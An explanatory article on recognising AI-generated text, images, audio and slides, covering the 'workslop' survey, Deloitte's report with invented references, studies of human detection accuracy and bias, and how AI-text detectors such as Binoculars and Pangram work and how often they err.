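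**Flat emphasis** arises because ordinary writing doesn't show which words to stress. In "The council chose the second plan", a speaker might stress "council" if the mayor wanted something else, or "second" if everyone had expected the first plan to win. Many older systems predicted an average. Suppose half of all speakers raise their pitch by 40 hertz on a word and the other half don't. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is a rise of 20 hertz, which suits neither reading. Newer systems choose one of the likely versions, so they sound livelier but can strongly stress the wrong word.

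**Mispronounced names** will probably last longer as a sign, because spelling often doesn't show how a name is pronounced. People in Cairo, Illinois, say "CARE-oh", but a generator may not if its training data mostly contains the Egyptian city's pronunciation. The sign is most useful when the supposed speaker is local, since a visitor would make the same mistake. A careful user can also fix the pronunciation by respelling the name in the script.

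**Missing breaths** are now mostly an outdated sign of AI narration. Older systems often learned from cleaned-up recordings or generated each sentence separately, so a narrator could talk for minutes without breathing. Newer systems imitate breathing, and many podcast editors cut breaths out of recordings of real people.

In January 2024 a recording spread that seemed to capture the principal of a Baltimore County high school making offensive remarks. Audio specialists told The Baltimore Banner that it was almost certainly AI-generated because of its flat tone, unusually clean background and lack of consistent breathing. These were reasonable signs at the time, but they couldn't show who had made the recording. According to the local television station WMAR, the police spent months on the case before they linked the school's athletic director to an email account that had circulated the recording.

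### Slides

In a typical slide generator, a language model first writes an outline with a heading and a few points for each slide. The software then puts this text into templates and may add icons, pictures and speaker notes. Most of the signs come from filling template spaces when there is nothing specific to put in them.

Suppose an employee asks an AI tool for eight slides on why customers leave, and attaches no data. One slide might have the heading "Key Drivers of Customer Churn" and three cards labelled "Pricing", "Service Quality" and "Product Fit". The **identical cards** make the three reasons look equally important, but the template's designer set their size without knowing which reason mattered most. There is **an icon for every point**, such as a price tag or a headset, because the template has a space for one.

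The **heading states no finding**. "Key Drivers of Customer Churn" would fit any company. Someone who had studied the customers might have written "Half of those who left in March had waited over a week for a reply". That sentence could be wrong, but a colleague could check it and the company could act on it.

**Charts without data or a source** are the most serious of these faults. A language model may invent the numbers for a chart, or an image generator may draw bars with no numbers behind them. Simple arithmetic catches some of these. If the axis starts at zero, a bar labelled 40 should be twice as tall as one labelled 20, and the slices of a pie chart should add up to 100 percent. In PowerPoint, an ordinary chart has a data sheet that users can open and edit, but a picture of a chart does not. But people also paste real charts as pictures, so a missing data sheet is only a reason to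 ask for the original file.

**Notes the speaker cannot explain** show up when someone asks a question. A model can write fluent notes about "churn", but the presenter may not know whether the word includes customers who stopped paying and later returned. Being unable to answer is better evidence of missing work than the slides' design. It can still mislead, because junior staff sometimes have to present slides a colleague made by hand.

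Newer tools vary their layouts more, and AI agents can build a correct chart from a spreadsheet. The visual signs will therefore keep fading, but slides will still lack findings and sources wherever the user supplied no evidence. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that employees were producing poor memos and PowerPoints long before AI, and calls consulting "ground zero for the overwrought slide deck".

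### The workslop survey

The word "workslop" comes from researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and at Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. BetterUp's examples include "slick slides" and lengthy reports.

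The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received. Most of it was sent between colleagues, but 18 percent went to managers and 16 percent came from them, according to The Decoder. Half of the recipients thought the sender less capable afterwards, and 42 percent less trustworthy.

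These findings depend on recipients' judgement of whether AI had produced a document and whether it was useless. The survey provided no way to check either judgement, and some recipients probably blamed AI for a colleague's ordinary bad work.

The cost estimate is weaker still. Respondents said that each incident took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Using their reported salaries, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* turns this into $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people:

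10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

The calculation is correct only if $186 is the cost for each *affected* employee. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* gives it as the cost per worker, but the average across the whole workforce is about $74.

A more important problem is that the two hours include time the recipient would have spent even without AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher who co-wrote the original article, told the accountancy publication AB Magazine that each instance takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. If so, AI is responsible for only about a sixth of the time. A sixth of $9 million is roughly $1.5 million, before subtracting the value of any time the senders saved. Liebscher's comparison makes it hard to accept BetterUp's claim that its $9 million is "a floor, not a ceiling".

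A second article from the same survey, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), reports that 53 percent of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or poor. The researchers blame overwork and vague orders from above, and 41 percent of respondents said their leaders had encouraged AI use without detailed instructions. In a related explanation, the economists Fahn and Li argue that employers judge people on visible products such as documents and slides, while checking takes time and hardly anyone sees it. Staff who respond to those incentives will produce more and check less, as the cheapest web publishers do.

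The article also claims that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%", but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that. Teams with more trust may also have lighter workloads or better managers, and people who like their colleagues may answer such questions differently. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the claim. Its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, co-wrote the article, and the company's infographic recommends its own platform as the remedy.

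A later preprint, *Workslop*, reports a representative survey of 962 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 38 percent said they had received workslop and lost an average of about 3.4 hours a month to it, and 52.7 percent said they had sent some. The differences from BetterUp's figures are small enough to be due to chance. But the preprint uses nearly the same definition and also relies on people's own accounts, so it would repeat any error caused by the wording or by faulty memory. A stronger test would give people unlabelled AI-generated and human-made documents for the same task and time how long they took to finish it.

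### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Expensive work can have the same faults. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department published the 237-page report that July.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book and its title was outside her field, and it turned out not to exist. Rudge found about 20 errors in all, including other invented references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

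In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It didn't publicly say that AI had caused the errors, though invented references like these are typical of language models.

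The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, but this did not reassure Rudge. He found that the new version sometimes replaced one false source with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. The recommendations may still be sound, since people can reach a good conclusion and invent the support for it later. But the department had paid for an expert review, and readers of the first version could not tell which parts rested on evidence.

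### Checks that outlast visual faults

Some checks work even when the generator has made no mistakes. One is to look for the earliest copy of a picture or recording. A reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online, may lead to an older version with its original caption, or to an account that posts similar images every day. It also catches real photographs with false captions, which a check for AI faults would miss. Finding no match proves little, because a new fake has no older copy and search engines miss private groups. The file itself may also contain a hidden mark or a signed record of its origin.

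For a public event, a second viewpoint is even better. If a crane falls in a busy street, several people will probably film it. Real recordings will agree on unplanned details, such as the order of the cars or the moment a siren starts. A forger can generate another angle, but has to keep these details consistent and make the two videos seem to come from unconnected people. A cropped or mirrored copy of the first video doesn't count. A single video is suspicious if the street was crowded, but normal for an empty road at night.

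With slides and reports, the simplest check is to ask the presenter for the source and recalculate one number from it. This tests the work whether a person or an AI made the slides. An employee who used AI to lay out a sound analysis can still show the spreadsheet behind it, and an invented figure has no source even if someone typed it by hand.

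## How well people recognise AI-generated material

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell AI-generated text from human writing, but some who regularly write and edit with chatbots are right nearly every time. For images, video and voices, study results depend heavily on which examples the researchers chose.

In most of these tests about half the items are AI-generated, so guessing gives a score of about 50 percent. The tests measure only whether people recognise where an item came from, not how good it is. The copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study hardly agreed on quality.

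### Tests of ordinary people

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of the 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than chance. Professionals did poorly too. In one study, 63 German university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI-generated academic texts and 64 percent of human ones. In several other studies, the judges thought the AI-generated documents were better written.

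Ramos's method somewhat understates people's accuracy, because it counts each judge as one observation, however many texts that judge read. Small studies can therefore hardly ever show that their judges did better than chance. Two people who rated application statements for a physical therapy course were 97 and 99 percent accurate, but by this method their result could still be luck.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also concludes that people can't recognise AI-written news, based on 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people. The evidence is weaker than it looks because about 98 percent of the texts came from AI, so perhaps 50 of the judgements concerned human writing. The six models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 2, are also now old. The reported figures are inconsistent too, since 1,054 people judging at least five texts each, as the paper reports, would have made more than 5,000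 judgements.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who received no feedback picked the human passage 55 percent of the time. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Jakesch and colleagues found an accuracy of 50 to 52 percent in six experiments with 4,600 people in 2023. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that these participants relied on misleading rules of thumb, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author.

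Outside an experiment, people usually have no reason to look for AI. In a small study that Ramos reviewed, women who knew their chat partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who were not warned. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave some Americans a political message from GPT-4o without naming its author. Of these readers, 39 percent thought a person had written it, 31 percent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

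Results for images vary much more. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell Midjourney pictures from real photographs and were right 54 percent of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged real portraits and ones from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and were right 85 percent of the time on average. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, which probably explains much of the gap. Accuracy also depends on the generator. In another study from Ramos's review, 104 adults identified 64 percent of AI-generated images overall but only 29 percent of those from the model FLUX.1-dev.

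In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged whether videos were real or fake and were right about 75 percent of the time. Many of the clips were real footage that AI had partly altered, and viewers found subtle changes harder to spot than an obvious change of style. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists labelled 22 clips. They caught 44.5 percent of the fakes and accepted 66.9 percent of the real clips, for an average accuracy of about 56 percent. Better generators may partly explain the lower score, but the two tests used different clips, so they can't show a trend.

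Ramos considers voices easier to recognise than images or text, though only three of the studies tested them. In one, by Barrington and colleagues, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60 percent of the time. They also mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) scored below chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, all of which newer voice generators can imitate.

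### Readers who work with AI text

The best evidence that people can recognise AI text comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The study used 150 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including National Geographic and The Wall Street Journal. A language model wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle, making 300 articles in five batches of 60.

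Freelancers read the articles in random order, without the titles, for $2 each. They judged whether each article was AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the clues they had used, and explained their reasoning in a paragraph. They received no feedback on which answers were right.

Five freelancers read the first batch of articles, in which the AI articles came from GPT-4o. The four who had never used chatbots for writing caught 57 percent of the AI articles but also mistook about 52 percent of the human ones for AI. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, made almost no mistakes.

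The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had worked as writers or editors. Five of them passed a test on five difficult articles, and four of those five got at least 90 percent of the first batch right. These four and the successful freelancer became the expert group. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the finding, since only five of the eleven frequent users qualified. A test of five articles is also crude, and some who failed it may have been good readers who did badly that day.

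The researchers took the majority verdict of the five experts as the group's answer. The group made one mistake in 300 articles, when it judged an AI article to be human. Because the researchers had used the first 60 articles partly to select the experts, one mistake in the other 240 is the fairer result.

Individual experts did less well. The table shows the percentage of AI articles each expert caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged as AI. In the third batch, a model had paraphrased the AI articles. For the last batch, the researchers had told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make its writing seem human.

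| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, made to seem human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| Expert 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| Expert 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Expert 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Expert 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
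| Majority | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

On average, an expert was wrong about 9 percent of the time. If five readers each make mistakes independently at that rate, at least three will be wrong on about 0.6 percent of articles, or about two in 300. The group made one mistake, which is close to this.

The experts' mistakes were probably fairly independent because they looked for different things. Expert 1 noticed the names of invented people, which was a sensible clue because an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 percent of the Claude ones. Expert 4 looked at how specific the details were, and Expert 5 at whether quotations sounded natural. Across the whole group, 53 percent of explanations mentioned vocabulary, 36 percent sentence structure, 25 percent grammar or punctuation, and 24 percent originality.

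The four unsuccessful freelancers considered vocabulary too, but they suspected any unusual word, while the experts knew which words chatbots overuse. The freelancers also expected human writing to be more grammatical than AI writing, when it is less so, and they took any neutral tone as a sign of AI.

For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list their clues, then gave o1-pro a guide made from those clues and asked it to write articles that would fool a reader using the guide. The experts became less confident, but their majority verdict was right on all 60 articles. The AI articles still had patterns that weren't in the guide, such as calling people "Dr." or "Prof." unusually often. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and missed every AI article in the batch.

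Ordinary readers may be easier to influence. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection before submitting their work. Judges compared texts by warned and unwarned writers, and chose the warned writer's text as the human one in 54 percent of 1,999 pairs.

None of the studies in Ramos's review repeats the experts' test with newer models. Russell and colleagues used models from 2024, and their experts relied most on vocabulary, which has since become plainer in the newest chatbots. The experts adapted to o1-pro, which was new to all of them, but their exact scores may not hold for models from 2026.

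### What separates good readers from the rest

Using AI a lot isn't enough to make someone good at recognising AI-generated material. One of the four unsuccessful freelancers used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations. In the Czech experiment, people who used AI more often were no more accurate. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises earlier work by Chein and colleagues that linked accuracy to skill at solving unfamiliar problems, but not to time spent online.

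Working with words isn't enough either, since the other three unsuccessful freelancers did some writing or editing. The experts had both kinds of experience, and may have learned the common patterns of AI text by editing it. But the groups are tiny, and the researchers chose the experts for their high scores, so the study can't show that practice made them good.

The experts also had more time and more text. They spent five to eight minutes on each article, and the articles averaged about 600 to 800 words, depending on the batch. The Czech passages had only about 100 words. Bestvater and colleagues measured 26 stock words per 10,000 on the web in early 2026. At that rate, a 700-word article contains nearly two stock words on average, while most 100-word passages contain none.

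Feedback helps too. Half of the Czech participants were told after each pair whether they had been right, and they averaged 65 percent correct, compared with 55 percent for the others. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each new pair, while the other group didn't improve. Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were nearly eight times higher when the human passage was the more readable one than when it wasn't. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three, which suggests that people had begun to drop the assumption.

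Milička and colleagues tested only one model in one session, so the skill of spotting AI text may not last or extend to text from other chatbots. Some of their AI passages were also easy to spot, such as one in which a mushroom expert begins four sentences in a row with "I love".

Other kinds of training have helped less. Short lessons before a test raised accuracy on GPT-3 text to only about 55 percent, and hearing examples of fake voices helped listeners only slightly. Pavão found little improvement when people repeated the image test. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, participants improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they got worse and called more texts fake, probably because they were tired.

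### Human work mistaken for AI

Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland, spends 40 hours a week visiting grocery stores for a newsletter about local deals. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, a Reddit user accused him of writing the newsletter with ChatGPT because it contained em dashes. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* reports that another Reddit user, Campbell, answered about a dozen such accusations in five months, the first after she tried to help a stranger.

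People in tests often mistake real material for AI-generated material. Viewers in *Reality Perception Gap* called a third of the real clips fake. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants initially called 63 percent of images fake. Being tested makes people more suspicious than they would be at home, but a rumour that an author used AI also makes them more suspicious.

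*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) examines who is suspected of using AI. In three experiments, 940 Americans read press releases attributed to freelancers, whose names and photographs were invented, and said whether they thought AI had written them. People had written all the releases, but the researchers had reworded half to sound more like AI, for instance by changing "help them rebuild" to "assist them in reconstructing".

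| Freelancer presented as | Share of ratings leaning towards AI |
|---|---|
| Man / woman | 42% / 35% |
| White / Black | 40% / 37% |
| East Asian / white American | 42% / 35% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant, but the difference between white and Black freelancers could easily be due to chance. The gap for East Asian freelancers was significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers accounted for the rewording. In every group, participants were much less willing to hire freelancers they suspected of using AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, willingness to hire fell from about 75 when participants were sure a person had written the text to about 40 when they were sure AI had. Part of this link may exist because readers who dislike a text suspect that AI wrote it.

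This experiment probably understates the problem for people who learned formal English as a second language. It changed the name above a text without adjusting the wording to match how that person would write, and in two of the three experiments the more formal wording clearly increased suspicion. *Writing by neurodivergent and ESL writers often mislabeled AI-generated* (Chaedrol, 2026) repeats the same concern from an article in Intelligencer. Detection software has also wrongly flagged such writers.

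*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor who was wrongly accused of using AI for emails, and an autistic student whose professor accused her of using AI. The student called her own writing "formulaic". These individual cases don't show how often such accusations happen.

People's confidence in their ability to spot AI-generated material is a poor guide to their accuracy. The four unsuccessful freelancers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.39. Czech participants who received no feedback did worst when they were most confident, and were then right less than half the time. For portraits, however, more confident people did tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.38), according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Overconfidence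 in spotting AI videos may also help them spread, since *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links it to people's intention to share.

### Whether suspicion is a useful filter

Readers have the most reason to be suspicious when authors hide their use of AI, because few other checks are left. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), the novelist Coral Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI.

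Readers' suspicions have sometimes pointed to real AI use. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers on social media questioned whether AI had been used to write it. The author, Mia Ballard, denies writing it with AI, but says that an editor used AI to revise an earlier, self-published version. *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports this from a Wired article in which the novelist Andrea Bartz warns of a witch hunt because anyone can accuse anyone.

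Jerry Falade's case supports Bartz's concern. In July 2026, Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas, had an offer of about $2.4 million for two crime novels. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that readers of the manuscript began to say it looked AI-generated, and that his agents withdrew it within days. Falade denies using AI and says he has dated drafts, notes and messages. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that the agency said it could no longer substantiate what he had told it about AI use. Nobody has established that AI wrote the book. Even a complete record of someone's typing wouldn't settle such a dispute, because a person can retype a chatbot's text.

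In *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) argues that publishers embrace AI themselves but demand proof of human work when Black writers succeed. Kadoma and colleagues found no extra suspicion of Black freelancers, but they tested routine press releases, so their study can't show whose success attracts public scrutiny.

How useful a reader's suspicion is depends mostly on the reader. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-generated. Readers like the four unsuccessful freelancers would flag 57 of these and 468 of the 900 human texts. Only 11 percent of their accusations would be right, compared with 10 percent if they picked texts at random. A typical expert working alone would flag 87 AI texts and about 50 human ones, so more than a third of the expert's accusations would still be false.

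A reader who skips an article on a hunch that AI wrote it loses little if the hunch is wrong, but an agent or teacher who acts on the same hunch can deprive someone of a contract or a degree. Agents and teachers should first look at drafts, check the sources and ask the writer about the work.

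## How detection software works and where it fails

A text detector scores a passage and flags it as AI-generated if the score passes a chosen threshold. The best detectors wrongly flag very little human writing and catch nearly all text that a chatbot wrote from a simple prompt. They are much less useful for text that a person wrote and a model then edited.

### Scoring how predictable a text is

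A program can run a text through a language model and record the probability the model gives to each word. AI-generated text tends to consist of probable words, because a similar model selected them by probability, while people more often use improbable ones.

Perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number. For a text of *L* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*_L)^(−1/*L*)

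Suppose a model is given the text "The library opens". It assigns "at" a probability of 0.5 and then "nine" a probability of 0.125. The product is 0.0625 and the perplexity of the two words is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If the text instead continues "at moonrise", and "moonrise" has a probability of 0.00005, the perplexity is 200. In practice, programs score words or parts of words and use the logarithm of perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order.

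Perplexity alone is a poor guide to whether a text is AI-generated, because it depends on the prompt as well as the author. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because few texts mention capybaras and black holes together, and a detector doesn't have the prompt that would make the word "capybara" predictable.

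Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related language models. It first calculates the log-perplexity of the text with one model. Then, at each position, it compares the two models' predictions for the next word and measures how improbable one model's likely words are to the other. The average of this second measure is the log cross-perplexity, which estimates how surprising a machine's own choices would be at the same points in the text. The score is a ratio:

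Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity of the two models

If both models give "nine" and "ten" a 50 percent chance each, that position adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the average in the denominator. If both give 100 words a 1 percent chance each, it adds ln 100, or 4.6. An unusual word therefore counts for less where many words could follow. Human texts score about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags any text that scores below 0.901 as AI-generated. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars flagged it correctly.

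In the 2024 tests, Binoculars detected more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, without any training on ChatGPT's output. It did worse on famous human texts, which models have memorised and can predict easily. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 11 that Hans and colleagues tried, including the US Constitution.

The method works less well than it used to. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Binoculars and three other free detectors on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 language model versions. With thresholds set to flag 1 percent of human abstracts, each detector missed more than two thirds of the rewrites from every version. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested two perplexity-based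 detectors, including Binoculars, on rewrites by 2026 models in an exaggerated AI style. Both did worse than chance, usually ranking the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. The second study used only 38 passages, and both studies tested rewrites of human work, which are harder to detect than text written from scratch.

### Training a classifier on examples

In the other main method, developers train a neural network to tell human and AI writing apart, using examples of each. They collect texts that people wrote before chatbots existed and have language models write a counterpart to each one, on the same subject and at a similar length. The pairing matters because if the human texts were mostly recipes and the AI texts mostly essays, the network could succeed just by recognising recipes.

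During training, the network gives each text a score *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 means AI-generated. The penalty is −ln(*s*) for an AI text and −ln(1 − *s*) for a human one. A human text with a score of 0.8 adds a penalty of 1.61, while one with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.11. The training software adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the total penalty, then repeats this many times. The developers don't specify which words or patterns the network should use, so they can't easily explain why it flagged a particular text.

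To reduce false positives, Pangram Labs says it also runs its trained detector on large collections of human writing, adds the texts wrongly flagged as AI-generated to the training data, and trains the detector again. After several rounds, the detector makes few mistakes on the kinds of writing in those collections, but it may be less reliable on kinds the company didn't collect.

Pangram's January 2026 model needs at least 75 words of text. It splits the text into sections and labels each one as human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated (Pangram, 2026). Because the network processes each section as a whole, the label on a sentence depends partly on its neighbours. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. In another trial, Pangram rated a 2024 magazine article as 93 percent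 human, but some of the passages it labelled human were attributed to ChatGPT in the article itself. Such a percentage summarises the whole document and doesn't reliably show who wrote a given sentence.

### Images, audio and video

Most detectors for other media are also trained classifiers. An image detector learns from real photographs and generated pictures, and can use traces that people can't see. For example, some generators work on a compressed grid and then expand it into pixels, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail, while a camera's sensor leaves its own noise. An audio detector often turns a recording into a chart of how strong each pitch is over time and looks for traces of the software that produced the sound. Video detectors can also compare neighbouring frames or check whether the lips match the speech.

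These traces are easily lost. Social media platforms compress and resize what users upload, screenshots discard part of the original data, and phone lines remove high and low pitches. New generators also leave different traces from older ones. A detector can therefore do very well on clean files from generators it was trained on and fail on a clip somebody saved from a messaging app.

No single accuracy figure fits all image, audio or video detectors. Clean portraits are a favourable case. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* found, as its title states, that software does better than people on these, and people averaged 85 percent in another portrait test. That result can't be applied to a compressed video or a cloned voice on the phone. An accuracy claim for those is of little use unless it names the generators and the kind of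 files tested.

### What a flag is worth

As the earlier example of 1,000 articles showed, a flag is worth less when AI-generated items are rare. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to 10,000 hypothetical items and a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate.

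| | 10% AI-generated | 1% AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated items | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-generated items flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human-made items flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

In the second pool, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would raise the share of flagged items that are AI-generated to 90 percent, while catching every AI-generated item would raise it only to 50 percent.

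Detector companies advertise their false positive rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004 percent for its own product on academic essays and cites 0.51 percent from Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism and AI use. If 1 percent of essays were AI-generated and each product caught 90 percent of them, about 99.6 percent of Pangram's flags would be correct, compared with 64 percent of Turnitin's. But each company measured its own rate on essays it chose, and Pangram made the comparison.

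### Vendors' claims and outside tests

Pangram publishes error rates for its detector. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates of 0.02 percent on 62,971 academic texts, 0.03 percent on about 100,000 news texts and 0.49 percent on poetry. It also reports that the detector missed 0.23 percent of AI-generated creative writing and 1.5 percent of a random sample of chatbot answers. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), the company claims one false positive in 24,000 documents for Pangram 4, released in July 2026.

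Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one built on RoBERTa, an older model. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The table shows the results when every detector flagged passages that scored 0.5 or more. The last column gives the range across the four language models.

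| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector missed few AI-generated texts only because it flagged almost every text. The paper's headline results are better than those in the table because the researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and genre after seeing which texts were AI-generated. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A teacher or editor who doesn't know which texts are AI-generated can't choose thresholds this way.

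About half of the passages came from novels published before 2000, which are probably easier to distinguish from chatbot prose than recent blog posts are. The sample is also too small to confirm the lowest vendor claims. Even if a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 percent interval), or 0.15 percent for this sample.

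Detectors also do well on simple output from newer models. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages and 297 that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short prompts. No detector missed more than two of the AI passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 had no false positives and caught 96.7 percent of fully AI-generated documents.

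### Why one study looks so much worse

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They had the model Gemini 3 Flash edit each abstract and write a new one from the full article. The table shows what share of each group the detectors flagged.

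| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI-edited, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI-edited, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written by AI from the article, both periods | 97% | 84–85% |

Only the first row measures false positives. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from before ChatGPT, which is consistent with the other tests.

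The second row covers abstracts whose authors may have used AI. Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had been used on at least 13 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024, so a perfect detector would presumably have flagged some abstracts in this row too. Karr and colleagues therefore call 14.9 and 8.9 percent "flag rates" and don't treat them as confirmed errors.

The rates differ greatly between fields, however. Pangram flagged 27 percent of the recent theology abstracts and 24 percent of those in political science, but only 10 percent in computer science and 2 percent in chemistry. Texts with more long words and academic vocabulary also received higher scores. Greater use of AI in theology and political science is a more likely explanation than Pangram mistaking wordy human prose for AI. Scholars in these fields presumably used similar vocabulary a decade earlier, and Pangram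 flagged none of their 152 abstracts from that time. The study doesn't rule out, though, that academics now write more like chatbots without using them.

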